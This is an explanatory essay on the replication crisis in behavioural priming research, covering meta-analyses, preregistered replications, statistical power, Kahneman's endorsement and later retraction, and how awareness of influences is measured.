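### What a new study should expect

The confidence interval of 0.33 to 0.40 describes uncertainty about the uncorrected average, not how much the effect varies from one study to another. With enough studies, the interval can be narrow even if half the primes have large effects and the other half have none.

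The variation is what matters to anyone planning an experiment, or claiming that a cue will influence people. A prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect of a new study, similar to the old ones, should fall 95 per cent of the time. Dai and colleagues do not give one, and Replication Index's *Priming* lists this among its objections, but the variances they report are enough to calculate it. Between samples the variance of the true effects is 0.03, and between effects within a sample it is 0.13. The total is 0.16, so the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.4, and the interval is

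0.37 ± 1.96 × 0.4, or about −0.4 to 1.15.

If the true effects follow a normal curve, about 18 per cent of them are below zero even before any correction for bias, meaning that the prime has the opposite of the predicted effect.

Replication Index applied the same calculation to the 15 tests of old-age primes published by 2012 and obtained a prediction interval from −0.1 to 1.0. The Brussels result of about −0.07 fell just inside it, so this early failure to replicate was consistent with the earlier studies.

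People who think priming depends on hidden conditions would expect effects to vary widely, but they can use that variation as evidence only if somebody identifies the conditions. Dai and colleagues tested more than a dozen possible moderators, with little success. Effects were somewhat larger for pictures than for words (0.43 and 0.34), and for socially desirable behaviour than for neutral behaviour (0.45 and 0.33). Whether people could consciously see the prime made no significant difference, nor did the share of primes among the words or pictures shown. Most of the variation remained unexplained. The blog's author argues that a claim that priming sometimes works is of little use until somebody can say when it does.

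One moderator, the value people placed on the primed goal, seemed to reverse the effect. When people had little reason to value the goal, words that named a behaviour or goal had an average effect of −0.45, compared with 0.38 when experimenters didn't try to change its value. This is plausible, since a person who doesn't care about achievement might well ignore the word "achieve". But only eight of the 862 effects came from such conditions, so the reversal is still a hypothesis to test in a new experiment.

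### Preregistered studies

Dai and colleagues' set includes only 13 preregistered effects, from three reports, and they average 0.02. The interval around that average excludes the overall average of 0.37 but includes the PET estimate of 0.15.

Dai and colleagues give several reasons for discounting these studies. Most were replications, which might have differed from the originals in their participants or setting. Some of the replicators' choices of method could also hide a real effect. Finally, failed replications may be more newsworthy than successful ones, which would bias publication towards failures.

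Each of these explanations could be true of particular studies. The last cannot explain the registered replication reports, because journals accept those before anyone knows the result. It is also inconsistent to treat researchers' freedom in how they analyse data as a serious problem for 13 preregistered effects while trusting the average of 843 effects from researchers who had more of that freedom.

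Research on money primes shows the same contrast in a larger literature. Lodder and colleagues, in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of money priming* (2019), combined 246 experiments and found an average effect of 0.31. According to Shanks and Vadillo, 62 per cent of the ordinary studies had positive results but only 11 per cent of the preregistered ones did. The average effect in the preregistered studies was 0.01. Effects were larger in small studies than in big ones, and larger in published studies than in unpublished ones. The variance that Lodder and colleagues report implies a prediction interval of about −0.36 to 0.98, nearly as wide as the one for priming in general.

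Preregistered studies leave less room for favourable analyses, which may explain why they find smaller effects. But researchers who preregister may also be more sceptical, and may pick findings they already doubt. This could explain part of the gap between 0.37 and 0.02 even if some primes work.

### Original authors and independent teams

Mac Giolla and colleagues compared six features of the studies. Whether an original author was involved in the replication predicted success far better than any other feature, and it accounted for over 98 per cent of the variation in true effects among the replications. Twelve of the 18 replications that involved an original author succeeded.

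The independent teams' results were consistent with one another as well as close to zero on average. The confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.03, and the prediction interval was about as narrow, so the results varied no more than chance would produce. If there is no effect, about one in 40 studies should still find a significant one in the predicted direction by chance. That would be one or two of the 52 studies, and it is unsurprising that none did.

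The zero should not be taken too literally. The large replication of the Donald experiment, for example, found a tiny, just-significant shift on one of its two measures. The replicated findings were also not a random sample. Independent teams tested 35 of the 49, and probably chose some because they seemed doubtful. Mac Giolla and colleagues accept this, but argue that advocates must now produce successful independent replications to convince sceptics.

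The original authors may have done so much better because they know things about running the experiment that the published method leaves out. They may also, without any dishonesty, have stopped collecting data at a favourable moment or left unsuccessful attempts unpublished.

The data fit selective reporting somewhat better than skill. Successful replications had a median of 60 participants and unsuccessful ones 132, although a real effect should be easier to detect in a larger sample. Only one of the 27 preregistered replications succeeded, compared with 11 of the other 43. But these features overlap, and the relationship between preregistration and success was not significant once Mac Giolla and colleagues accounted for several replications sharing the same original study. The comparison cannot separate the two explanations with certainty.

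### A photograph in a call centre

The dispute over goal priming at work concerns much the same problem, but here the effect would have obvious practical value. In 2009 Shantz and Latham reported that employees of a fund-raising call centre raised nearly 30 per cent more money when they had seen a photograph of a woman winning a race.

Chen, Latham and two colleagues combined studies of primed goals in *An enumerative review and a meta-analysis of primed goal effects on organizational behavior* (2021) and found an average effect size of 0.45 across 40 effects. Eight effects from field studies averaged 0.68, which was larger than the laboratory average.

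Shanks and Vadillo considered this implausible. A meta-analysis of 384 effects of explicitly set goals had found an average of 0.34, so a photograph would have to be twice as effective as giving people an explicit goal. They also disputed the choice of studies, noting that one of the eight "field" experiments had asked commuters at a railway station to think of uses for a coat hanger.

Shanks and Vadillo assembled 13 field effects with 683 participants and obtained an uncorrected average of 0.64, almost the same as before. But the smaller studies had reported much larger effects. They then used the simulations by Carter and colleagues to rule out correction methods that too often find an effect where there is none. Of the two methods that remained, a selection model gave 0.30, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.70, and PET gave −0.71. Taken literally, the second figure would mean that photographs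 of winners make people work much worse. Shanks and Vadillo attribute the negative sign to chance, and they warn against trusting either number too far because there are only 13 effects.

Latham, once a sceptic about priming, replied with colleagues in *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship* (Latham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). They found an average of 0.67 across 11 field effects. They left out two effects from an experiment with election canvassers, because canvassers are unpaid volunteers and knocking on more doors doesn't necessarily persuade more voters. Those two were among the three smallest effects in Shanks and Vadillo's set and came from its largest samples. But Latham and colleagues also left out the largest effect, because of its design.

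The two teams disagree mainly about whether to trust an uncorrected average of small studies, rather than about which studies to include, since their uncorrected averages are nearly identical. Latham and colleagues concede that each field experiment has low power, because companies won't hire extra staff to enlarge a study's sample, but argue that a meta-analysis solves this by pooling the data. Pooling does reduce random error. However, if unsuccessful experiments were not published, the average of the published ones will still be too high, however many there are.

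They had asked an outside researcher to test for publication bias, and she found very little in the full set. She did not test the field studies separately because, they write, with so few of them "the possibility of a publication bias is self-evident". This concedes most of Shanks and Vadillo's argument, since the two claim only that the evidence falls short of showing that photographs have an effect at work. With about 30 people in each group, these experiments would have had a 31 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.30.

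### The case for hidden conditions

There are theoretical reasons, apart from the need to explain the failed replications, to think that priming depends on conditions. In the original theory, an activated concept automatically produces the associated behaviour. *Behavioral Priming 2.0* (2017) contrasts this with newer theories in which the effect depends on how a person actively interprets what has come to mind. If the newer theories are right, the same word could affect people differently depending on how they interpret it, and a method that worked in one place could fail in another.

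According to Mac Giolla and colleagues, Joseph Cesario argued in 2014 that researchers cannot tell from a failed replication whether the original finding was false or some unknown condition was missing, because nobody yet knows all the conditions that priming depends on. Wolfgang Stroebe and Fritz Strack separately made the same argument that year. Stroebe later added that copying a procedure exactly can be a mistake. Words that suggested a stereotype to American students in the 1990s may suggest something else to other people now.

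That last point is sound, and the Brussels team had allowed for it when choosing their old-age words. But the general argument is too broad, because it also implies that a successful study cannot show whether an effect is real or came from some unknown flaw.

Daniel Simons replied, also in 2014, that it is unclear what a finding contributes to knowledge if only one team can produce the effect, under conditions that nobody can state or test. He regards repetition by the original team as a suitable first step, after which others verify the result.

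Mac Giolla and colleagues add that more than 160 researchers took part in the independent replications. The defence works only if all 52 attempts missed the necessary conditions. If some teams had met them and others had not, the results would have varied by more than chance, and they did not. A defender could still save the experiments by saying that only the original researchers can meet such demanding conditions, but would then have to give up the claim that made the experiments important, that ordinary cues influence people in everyday life.

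### Were the participants paying attention?

Baumeister, Bushman and Tice (2023), in *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology*, propose a more specific condition, participants' engagement in the experiment. They reviewed 36 projects that each had many laboratories repeat one social-psychology experiment. Only four projects succeeded and 27 failed completely. Baumeister and colleagues suspect that many participants were hardly engaged.

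Many projects discarded 20 to 40 per cent of their data, and some more than half, often because participants had failed attention checks. Several also reported failed manipulation checks, which test whether the treatment did what it was supposed to do. An experiment cannot show the effects of sadness if its sad film does not make people sad. Baumeister and colleagues point out that an original researcher has a strong reason to make sure participants are involved, while someone contributing one sample among 30 may just want to finish. They also found that none of the complete failures included live social interaction, whereas most of the full and partial successes did.

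Where a manipulation check failed, Baumeister and colleagues' argument is correct, and critics should not count that study as evidence against the theory. But the argument supports priming less than it supports other effects because, as they write, priming experiments, original or repeated, rarely check whether the prime activated the intended idea. A missing check casts as much doubt on the successes as on the failures. They count one success in 17 multi-site attempts to replicate priming, and do not trust it. In that study, participants expected people to save less water when those people were called "consumers" instead of "individuals", perhaps only because "consume" is the opposite of "conserve".

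Baumeister and colleagues noticed the pattern with live interaction after the results were in, and they had few successes to compare. The pattern also fits the history of priming poorly, since the Brussels participants dealt with an experimenter in person and still did not slow down.

The idea that priming needs motivated people can be tested more directly by looking at how much participants valued the primed goal. Weingarten and colleagues found larger effects when participants valued it more, and Baumeister and colleagues rely on this result. Dai and colleagues found no such advantage in the larger set of studies. For words naming a behaviour or goal, the average effect was 0.40 when experimenters had raised the goal's value and 0.38 when they had not. For other primes, it was 0.18 when they had raised the value and 0.37 when they had not, the opposite of what we would expect if engagement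 mattered. Valuing a goal is not quite the same as paying attention to an experiment, but the best available evidence gives the engagement argument little support.

### Many choices by the same person

The best positive evidence for priming comes from within-person experiments, in which each participant sees many primes of every kind and responds to each one. Mac Giolla and colleagues excluded these experiments because most of the published reports did not give the figures needed to calculate a comparable d. The figure of 0 out of 52 therefore applies only to studies that compared different groups of people.

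Keith Payne and colleagues used such a design in *Replicable Effects of Primes on Human Behavior* (2016). Participants in a gambling game repeatedly chose whether to bet or pass, and just before each choice they saw a word related to one option or the other. Words about betting made them bet more often. The words gave them no reason to bet, so an irrelevant cue affected a real choice.

Sherman and Rivers (2021), in *A Final Word on Train Wrecks*, point to several similar tasks. In the weapons identification task, for example, a face appears briefly before a picture of a gun or a tool, and the race of the face influences which object people report seeing. Sherman and Rivers say researchers have replicated such effects many times, including in preregistered studies.

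Sherman and Rivers were answering commentaries by Christine Harris and colleagues and by Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, among others. Harris and colleagues had found it awkward that Sherman and Rivers cited individual papers for these effects but no large preregistered replications. Sherman and Rivers replied that nobody demands such replications for ordinary semantic priming. They also recalled an email discussion in which sceptics kept asking for one replicable example of social priming, but said that any within-person effect someone suggested was not really social priming. They concluded that these critics have come to use "social priming" to mean whatever fails to replicate.

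This complaint is partly fair, because the gambling studies are evidence against the claim that no prime affects behaviour. But the critics' distinction is not arbitrary. In the gambling game, as in masked response priming, which nobody disputes, the word points to one of two responses that the participant is already preparing. Evidence that a word can influence a close decision in the next second does not make it much more likely that a list of words will change how someone walks down a corridor minutes later.

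Sherman and Rivers also object that replicators have chosen experiments because they were surprising, famous or easy to run, and have never sampled the literature systematically. They say nobody knows whether a fair sample would replicate better.

### How to test the defence fairly

Researchers have tested two specific conditions. Dijksterhuis suggested that professor primes work only on men, but the 40-laboratory replication did not support this. Kay and Ross reported in 2003 that words about cooperation or competition had a stronger effect on players of the Prisoner's Dilemma who first said how they interpreted the game. In this game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate. Belaus, Reyna and Freidin (2018), in *Testing the effect of cooperative/competitive priming on the Prisoner's Dilemma*, repeated the whole design, with and without that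 first step, and could not reproduce the result despite higher statistical power. They did not have the original materials, so the test was imperfect.

Both teams built the supposed condition into the experiment, and any fair test would have to do the same. To test the claim that priming needs engaged participants, researchers should randomly assign some people to a procedure that engages them and others to one that does not, and prime half of each group. Defenders of the claim should say beforehand which procedure counts as engaging and which result would count against the claim. Researchers could use a separate group from the same population to check whether the priming words bring the intended idea to mind.

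Such a test needs large samples. If a prime has an effect of 0.4 on engaged people and none on others, about 200 engaged participants are enough to detect the effect with 80 per cent power. Showing that the effect depends on engagement, with the same power, takes nearly 800 participants, or about 5,600 if the effect on engaged people is only 0.15. The replication of the Donald experiment had roughly 5,600 participants, so a test of that size is feasible for a large collaboration.

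Researchers could address the complaint about selection by drawing the findings at random from the published literature. They could investigate why original authors succeed so much more often by having the original team and several independent teams run the same preregistered protocol, with someone else assigning participants and analysing the data. If the original team still found an effect of about 0.4 and the others found none, there would be a real condition to look for. If the original team found no effect either, skill would no longer be a good explanation for its earlier successes.

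## Why did the published studies mislead careful readers such as Kahneman?

Daniel Kahneman, who won the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics for his research on judgement, gave behavioural priming its most influential endorsement. In the fourth chapter of his best-selling *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he described the slow-walking experiment and others like it. In one, people voted for school funding more often when the polling station was in a school. In another, people paid more for their coffee when a poster of staring eyes hung in the kitchen. Kahneman expected readers to doubt these results and told them that "disbelief is not an option".

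Few people were better prepared than Kahneman to see the problem, because he and Tversky had warned in their first joint paper, in 1971, that researchers put too much trust in small samples.

### The argument for belief

Kahneman explained his reasoning most fully in 2017, in a comment on a blog post, *Reconstruction of a Train Wreck* (Schimmack, Heene and Kesavan, 2017). His argument in the book amounts to this:

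1. Many studies, from many laboratories, report that primes change behaviour.
2. Reputable journals published them, and the researchers did not make up the results.
3. The results are statistically significant, and so many significant results would be very unlikely if primes had no effect.
4. Therefore the main conclusions are true, and readers must accept them however implausible they seem.

Journals had published many priming studies. Fabrication was a problem in the field, and Yong, in *Psychology Receives Challenge to Clean Up Its Act*, names three social psychologists who had used priming techniques and were exposed for fraud: Diederik Stapel, Dirk Smeesters and Lawrence Sanna. But these frauds are not why Kahneman's argument fails. Simons and Chabris (2023), in *Suspect primes*, allow that he may have been right that nobody invented the findings he cited.

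The argument fails at the third premise. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a large number of significant results only if failed studies are published too, and if each researcher planned one analysis and reported it. Kahneman had assumed both without saying so. In 2017 he still thought that readers should not reject well-supported conclusions just because they seem implausible, and gave climate change as an example. But he added that the argument "only holds when all relevant results are published".

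Another case from 2011 shows why the missing condition matters. Social psychology's most prestigious journal published nine experiments by Daryl Bem, with a run of significant results that appeared to show people sensing future events, but hardly anybody believed them. Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018) list Bem's article first among the events that drove psychologists to re-examine their methods. The comparison with priming is imperfect because Bem's experiments came from one researcher and the priming studies from many, but it shows that several significant results in a good journal do not compel readers to believe a finding.

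### What a study of 30 people can find

An experiment with 15 people in each group gives a significant result only if the observed d is at least about 0.75. Suppose the true effect of old-age words on walking is about 0.4, close to what Replication Index estimates from the studies published by 2012. An experiment of this size then has slightly under 20 per cent power, and two in a row will both reach significance about 4 per cent of the time. Each significant result will also overstate the true effect by a factor of nearly two or more.

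Readers can learn almost nothing about the size of a true effect from the size of a significant result in a study of 30 people. In studies that small, significant results in the predicted direction average a d of about 0.98 if the true d is 0.4, and about 0.91 if the prime has no effect. The two walking experiments of 1996 reported 1.04 and 0.79, which average 0.92. Readers naturally took these large numbers as a sign of a powerful effect, but any significant result from a study this size would have been about as large.

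A 4 per cent chance does not show that Bargh and his colleagues did anything wrong. When many laboratories try many primes, some will succeed twice in a row by luck, and those experiments become famous. Replication Index also suggests that something specific to the New York materials may have enlarged the effect. For example, the word "Florida" might have made students think of an easy-going southern way of life rather than old people.

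Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1971 that they refused to believe a serious researcher would knowingly accept a 50 per cent risk of failing to confirm a correct hypothesis. If the true effect size was 0.4, the walking experiments had about an 80 per cent risk of failing to detect it.

### What a significant result is worth

Low power also makes it less likely that a significant result is real. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas about primes, of which 100 are correct, and each test has 20 per cent power. They will get 20 significant results from the correct ideas. With a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, they will also get 45 from the 900 incorrect ones. Only 20 of the 65 significant results, or 31 per cent, are real. This is an application of Bayes' rule:

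probability that the effect is real = (prior × power) / (prior × power + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate)

The prior is the probability that the effect is real before anyone runs the study, here 10 per cent.

The 5 per cent rate assumes that researchers choose a single analysis in advance. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated experiments with no real effect in which the researcher could make choices that were common at the time. Measuring two related outcomes, and reporting either one or their average, raised the false-positive rate to 9.5 per cent. The rate rose to 30.9 per cent when the researcher could also add ten people to each group after a non-significant first test and try analyses that took account of gender. It reached 60.7 per cent when the researcher could also drop one of three experimental conditions.

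Simmons and colleagues showed that this could happen with real data by using the same freedom in an experiment with 20 students. Those who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" turned out to be nearly a year and a half younger than those who heard a different song, and the difference was statistically significant.

The table shows what happens to the 1,000 ideas under different assumptions.

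| False-positive rate | Power | Real effects found | False positives | Share of significant results that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 5% | 20% | 20 | 45 | 31% |
| 30% | 20% | 20 | 270 | 7% |
| 30% | 53% | 53 | 270 | 16% |

The figure of 7 per cent is too pessimistic. It implies that a significant result makes the effect less likely than it was before the study, but as Lakens and Etz (2017) point out in *Too True to be Bad*, a researcher who tries several analyses will also detect real effects more often. If we treat the extra freedom as a looser threshold for significance, power for a true d of 0.4 rises to about 53 per cent, and a significant result raises the probability of a real effect only from 10 to 16 per cent.

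The answer also depends on the prior. Priming suited Kahneman's account of associative memory, so he may well have started nearer 50 per cent than 10. One significant result would raise a prior of 50 per cent to 80 per cent if the analysis was planned, and to 64 per cent if it was flexible.

Kahneman's argument relied on many studies, and several significant results are much better evidence than one. If a test has 20 per cent power and a 5 per cent false-positive rate, each significant result multiplies the odds that the effect is real by four. Five independent tests of the same effect, all significant, would raise the probability that it is real from 10 per cent to 99 per cent.

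However, each failure should reduce the odds that the effect is real to about 84 per cent of their previous value. If 20 failures accompany the five successes, as we would expect with 20 per cent power, the probability that the effect is real is 79 per cent. If 95 failures accompany them, as we would expect from chance alone, the probability is about one in 100,000. When nobody publishes the failures, a reader sees the same five successes in either case.

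### An audit of the priming chapter

Readers can check whether published experiments succeed suspiciously often, even though they cannot count the unpublished ones. Kahneman wrote in 2017 that the unanimity of the priming results had impressed him, but it should have worried him, because even good studies of real effects sometimes fail. Lakens and Etz calculate that if six studies each have 89 per cent power, the chance that at least one fails is slightly more than half.

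Schimmack and colleagues applied this kind of check to the studies that Kahneman cited in his chapter. For each study they calculated the observed power, which is the power it would have if the true effect were as large as the reported one. Observed power depends only on the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme by chance. It is 50 per cent for a study that only just reaches significance, with p = 0.05, and 80 per cent for one with p = 0.005.

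The median observed power of the 31 studies was 57 per cent, yet all 31 were significant by the standards their authors had used. The R-Index, which Schimmack devised, takes the gap between the success rate and the observed power and subtracts it from the observed power:

57 − (100 − 57) = 14

Kahneman was writing about discoveries, so he naturally cited studies that had worked. That explains some of the perfect record, but not the pattern within individual papers. Schimmack and colleagues list nine tests from the 2006 paper on money and helpfulness. All nine are significant, and eight of the p-values fall between 0.02 and 0.05. Multiplying the tests' observed powers gives a probability below 1 per cent that all nine would be significant. With 80 per cent power, more than half of the tests should have produced p-values below 0.01.

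The index would be about 22 if every effect were zero and journals published only significant results, because the p-values would then be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. The actual index of 14 is therefore no higher than we would expect from a literature with no real effects, though with so few studies the difference between 14 and 22 could easily be chance. An index of 14 also does not mean that 14 per cent of the studies would replicate. The audit's tables list 29 tests, not 31, but the median is 57 per cent either way.

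Schimmack and colleagues also tried a second method that allows power to differ between studies. They estimated a replication rate of 14 per cent, but the confidence interval extended above 50 per cent. In his later review of the whole book, *A Meta-Scientific Perspective on "Thinking: Fast and Slow"* (2020), Schimmack decided that the mean was a better basis for the index than the median. This raised the priming chapter's score to 19, still the lowest in the book.

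The average shows that the chapter's evidence as a whole was much weaker than its unbroken run of successes suggested, but it cannot show which findings are false. The audit gave a perfect score to an experiment in which people who nodded while listening to an editorial agreed with it more than people who shook their heads.

### Failures that looked like discoveries

Journals did publish some failures, but in a form that made them look like successes. Dijksterhuis and colleagues published the clearest example in 1998, two years after the original walking experiment. Their two comparisons between old-age words and neutral words gave small, non-significant effects, but those comparisons were not the main point of their paper.

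Some of their primed participants also made a judgement about Princess Juliana, the elderly Dutch Queen Mother. These participants then walked *faster* than both the neutral group and those who had only read the old-age words. Dijksterhuis and colleagues concluded that a stereotype makes people behave like the group, but that thinking about a specific member makes them behave in the opposite way. They acknowledged that the weak effect of the ordinary prime was "somewhat surprising", and suggested that an extra judgement task before the walk had almost eliminated it.

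The contrast effect was significant in both studies and may have been real. But if a harmless extra task can remove about three-quarters of the slow-walking effect, that effect was far more fragile than the 1996 paper implied. Few readers would have learned this from a paper presented as a new discovery about stereotypes.

Several papers found no significant overall effect but reported one that depended on the person or the conditions. In 2002, Hull and colleagues reported that old-age words slowed highly self-conscious people, although the overall effect was not significant in either of their two studies. In 2008, Jeffries and Fazio found no overall effect, but the result depended on the rule people followed for when to stop working on a set of anagrams.

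To claim that something moderates a priming effect, a researcher needs a significant interaction, meaning that the prime's effect differs between two conditions or two kinds of people. A paper can report one even if the prime has no effect on average. Each possible moderator also gives the researcher another chance of a significant result. According to Replication Index, Bargh later cited several of these papers in support of priming without noting that none had reproduced the basic difference between primed and unprimed people.

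Failed replications mostly went unpublished unless they also found an interesting interaction. In 2012 the psychologist Matthew Lieberman mentioned that his own laboratory had failed to replicate the walking experiment. He said it was hard to know what to make of such unpublished failures because they had not been peer reviewed. But journals rarely accepted failed replications, so almost none could have met that standard.

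### The letter of 2012

Kahneman remained confident after the first well-known failed replication. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration* (Kahneman, 2022), he recalled that a former student once told him she doubted the walking study and wanted to repeat it. He advised her not to, because he thought she would fail and so would he. He believed such experiments needed a kind of directorial skill that Bargh had and they lacked.

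After the Brussels team published their results, Kahneman volunteered for a workshop on the problem to defend this view. He was struck by how strongly the other participants had turned against priming. On 26 September 2012 he sent a letter to a group of priming researchers, most of whose names Bargh had supplied. Decision Science News' *Kahneman on the storm of doubts surrounding social priming research* reproduces the letter.

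In the letter, Kahneman called himself a "general believer" and doubted that newcomers to the field could replicate its results properly. He warned that he saw "a train wreck looming" because he was worried about the field's reputation, and especially about young researchers who would soon be looking for jobs. People often remember the letter as turning against priming, and Schimmack and colleagues write that Kahneman distanced himself from Bargh's research in it, but the text doesn't support either reading.

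Kahneman proposed that five established laboratories each choose a recent priming effect they considered robust. Each laboratory would then repeat the experiment of the next one in the chain. They would exchange visits to check the procedure, use larger samples and promise to publish whatever they found. He thought that four successes out of five would immediately restore the field's standing. This would not have been hard to achieve, because an experiment with 400 participants has about a 98 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.4 standard deviations.

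The letter leaked, and *Nature* reported it a week later. Yong quotes Norbert Schwarz, one of the recipients, who said there was no evidence that priming studies were less replicable than other work and compared the dispute to the one over climate change. He was willing to join a chain of replications, but not one aimed at a single area of research.

Nobody organised the chain. Kahneman eventually concluded that priming researchers believed their findings but were not confident that they could reproduce them. That may be right, but they also had other reasons to hold back. Bargh, for example, told a journalist that he would not ask graduate students who were worried about their careers to spend time on research with such a bad name. Much the same fear had led Kahneman to write the letter.

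### What Kahneman took back

When Schimmack and colleagues published their audit in February 2017, Kahneman replied in the comments. Retraction Watch confirmed with him that the reply was genuine (*I placed too much faith in underpowered studies*). He accepted the main conclusions but gave no opinion on the statistical method or on any particular study. He wrote that studies with low power must sometimes fail even when the hypothesis is true, so the absence of failures showed that something was wrong with the published record. He saw that this also undermined the meta-analyses and conceptual replications that had seemed to support priming.

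Kahneman also acknowledged the irony that he had forgotten the lesson of his first paper with Tversky, "Belief in the Law of Small Numbers". The title is a joke about the law of large numbers, which says that averages from very large samples come close to the true value. People tend to expect the same of small samples. According to Daniel Engber's *The Irony Effect* (2016), the paper grew out of Kahneman's own repeated use of samples that were too small, despite his training. Tversky gave a questionnaire to researchers at two scientific conferences, including specialists in mathematical psychology, and many made the same mistake. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that expertise gave little protection, and Kahneman's chapter on priming, forty years later, is further evidence for that conclusion.

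Kahneman still believed that a prime can influence what people do, sometimes without their awareness, because each part of the process has support: semantic priming, the processing of unseen stimuli, and the tendency of a thought to prepare an action. But he withdrew the claim that the effects were as large and reliable as his chapter had suggested.

This is a reasonable argument that some such effects exist, but it does not support effects that last for minutes. The psychologist Jeff Bowers pointed out below Kahneman's comment that masked primes influence people for only seconds. Another commenter replied that some semantic effects last longer when people have to judge a word's meaning, so the limit may depend on the task.

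Five years later, Kahneman said in his lecture that losing the evidence had changed his mind about the studies, but he could not think of a single important opinion about how the mind works that he had given up as a result. He offered this as an example of belief perseverance, the tendency to keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was worthless. He may be right, but it is also possible that the priming studies had never supported those opinions as much as he once thought, and that his other evidence was enough.

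### Was it reasonable to believe in 2011?

Kahneman could not have seen some of what misled him. He could not know how many failed experiments had gone unpublished, and the failures that were published looked like discoveries about moderators. The Brussels replication appeared after his book. Simmons and colleagues posted their simulations only in May 2011, so he could hardly have built a book published that year around them. He also relied on specialists in a field that was not his own, as anyone who writes about a whole science must.

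But the papers Kahneman cited contained other warning signs. He said he had known that the samples were small and the effects perhaps implausibly large. Simons and Chabris point to an experiment in which pictures of classrooms and lockers increased support for school funding. Kahneman reported in his chapter that the pictures had a larger effect than the difference between parents and other voters, and he presented this as a sign of how powerful priming is. Even without knowing any statistics, a reader could doubt that a few pictures affect such a vote more than having children does.

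Psychologists had also known for decades that their journals published few failures, which the statistician Theodore Sterling documented in 1959. From that and the small samples, readers could have worked out that the literature contained too many successes. Kahneman agreed. "I knew all I needed to know to moderate my enthusiasm," he wrote, "but I did not think it through."

In 2011 it was reasonable to think that primes probably had some influence on behaviour, though not to tell readers that they had no choice but to believe it. Andrew Gelman, in *I disagree with Alan Turing and Daniel Kahneman regarding the strength of statistical evidence* (2014), compares Kahneman's remark with one from 1950 by the mathematician Alan Turing, who called the statistical evidence for telepathy "overwhelming". Gelman objects that both men left no room for an open mind, not that they took a strange idea seriously.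 A reader can consider an effect possible, or even likely, and still wait for a larger study.

Kahneman later said in a New York Times interview, quoted in Althouse's *When I see a surprising finding, my default is not to believe* (2023), that he had once tended to believe any surprising finding and now tended not to. This scepticism would have protected him from the priming studies, but surprise is a crude test. Many of his own discoveries with Tversky were also surprising, and Engber notes that large replications of their classic experiments have so far succeeded.

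## Were people unaware of what influenced them?

Priming researchers claimed that cues change what people do and that people are unaware of it. Even if the old-age words had slowed students down, comparing primed students with unprimed ones would not show whether the primed students knew they had been influenced. To call the effect unconscious, a researcher also has to measure what the students were aware of.

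In the usual theory of priming, as Shanks and Vadillo describe it, a cue automatically activates ideas "in the absence of awareness", and those ideas then influence judgements and actions. Ben Newell and David Shanks, who also led the nine experiments on professors and quiz scores, make the most thorough criticism of such claims in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014). They count someone as aware of something if that person can report it when asked carefully. By that standard, they find little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions.

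### Five places where awareness could be missing

Newell and Shanks start from the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s. People often have to judge something they cannot observe directly, so they rely on cues. A doctor cannot see a disease, for example, and has to infer it from symptoms, each of which is an imperfect guide. In a diagram of the model, lines spread out from the disease to the symptoms and come together again in the doctor's judgement, like light passing through a lens. Awareness could be missing at five points:

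- **A, the fact being judged.** A doctor's later diagnoses might change because of feedback on earlier ones that the doctor never consciously noticed.
- **B, the link between cue and fact.** The doctor sees a symptom but does not know that it predicts the disease.
- **C, the cue itself.** A diner's choice depends on where a dish appears on the menu, but the diner never registered its position.
- **D, the use of the cue.** The doctor knows what a breast scan shows but is wrong about how those features affected the diagnosis.
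- **E, the judgement.** A lawyer rejects a possible juror because he has judged the juror to be racially biased, without realising that he has made any such judgement.

People can be aware of a cue without knowing that they used it. In the walking experiment, students had to read every word, but they may have missed the theme the words shared, its effect on their pace, or the fact that they were walking slowly. A report that participants were "unaware" is hard to interpret unless it specifies what they were unaware of.

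### Four criteria for measuring awareness

Asking people what influenced them is a measurement like any other, and it can miss things. Newell and Shanks give four criteria for doing it well. The last column of the table shows how a researcher could fail to meet them in the walking experiment.

| Criterion | What it requires | A way to fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Answers do not depend on things that have no effect on the behaviour, such as a wish to please | A student notices the theme but keeps quiet to avoid spoiling the study |
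| Relevance | The question concerns the information that actually led to the behaviour | The researcher asks about old age, but the words worked by making students thoughtful |
| Immediacy | The question comes during the behaviour or straight after it | The student has forgotten the theme by the time the questions begin |
| Sensitivity | The conditions make it as easy as possible to recall what one knew | The researcher asks "Did you notice anything?" when a list of the words would have jogged the student's memory |

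Doyen and colleagues showed that how aware participants seem depends on how they are asked. Bargh and colleagues had asked increasingly specific questions and found that only one of 19 participants was aware of an influence. When Doyen's team asked similar questions, only four of the 60 primed participants said that the sentences had to do with old people. But the team also showed everyone pictures of an athlete, an Arab person, a disabled person and an elderly person, and asked which group the sentences might have been about. The primed participants chose the elderly person more often than chance would predict.

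Doyen and colleagues concluded that most of the primed participants were aware of the theme. Their result doesn't establish this, because a group can beat chance if a few people know the answer and the rest guess. The picture test may also be too sensitive. If the words activated the idea of old age, that could have led people to choose the picture without knowing why, in which case the test measured priming instead of awareness.

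About 96 per cent of participants saw no connection between the sentences and their walking speed. This is not evidence of an unnoticed influence, because the words had not slowed them. The team's second experiment is more informative because primed participants did walk more slowly when the experimenters expected them to. When rating their own pace, they tended to say they had slowed down, but almost none connected this with the sentences.

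### Four pairs of stockings

Newell and Shanks trace much of the confidence in unconscious influences to Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper. In its survey, shoppers favoured the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings, said they had chosen for quality and denied that position mattered. Nisbett and Wilson took this to show that people did not know what had caused their choice.

Newell and Shanks credit another explanation to Smith and Miller (1978). People usually look at a row of goods one at a time from left to right, and Wilson and Nisbett confirmed that these shoppers did. If a shopper prefers each new pair that is at least as good as the last, the second pair becomes the favourite because it is as good as the first. The third then replaces the second, and the fourth replaces the third. The shopper ends up with the rightmost pair without considering its position.

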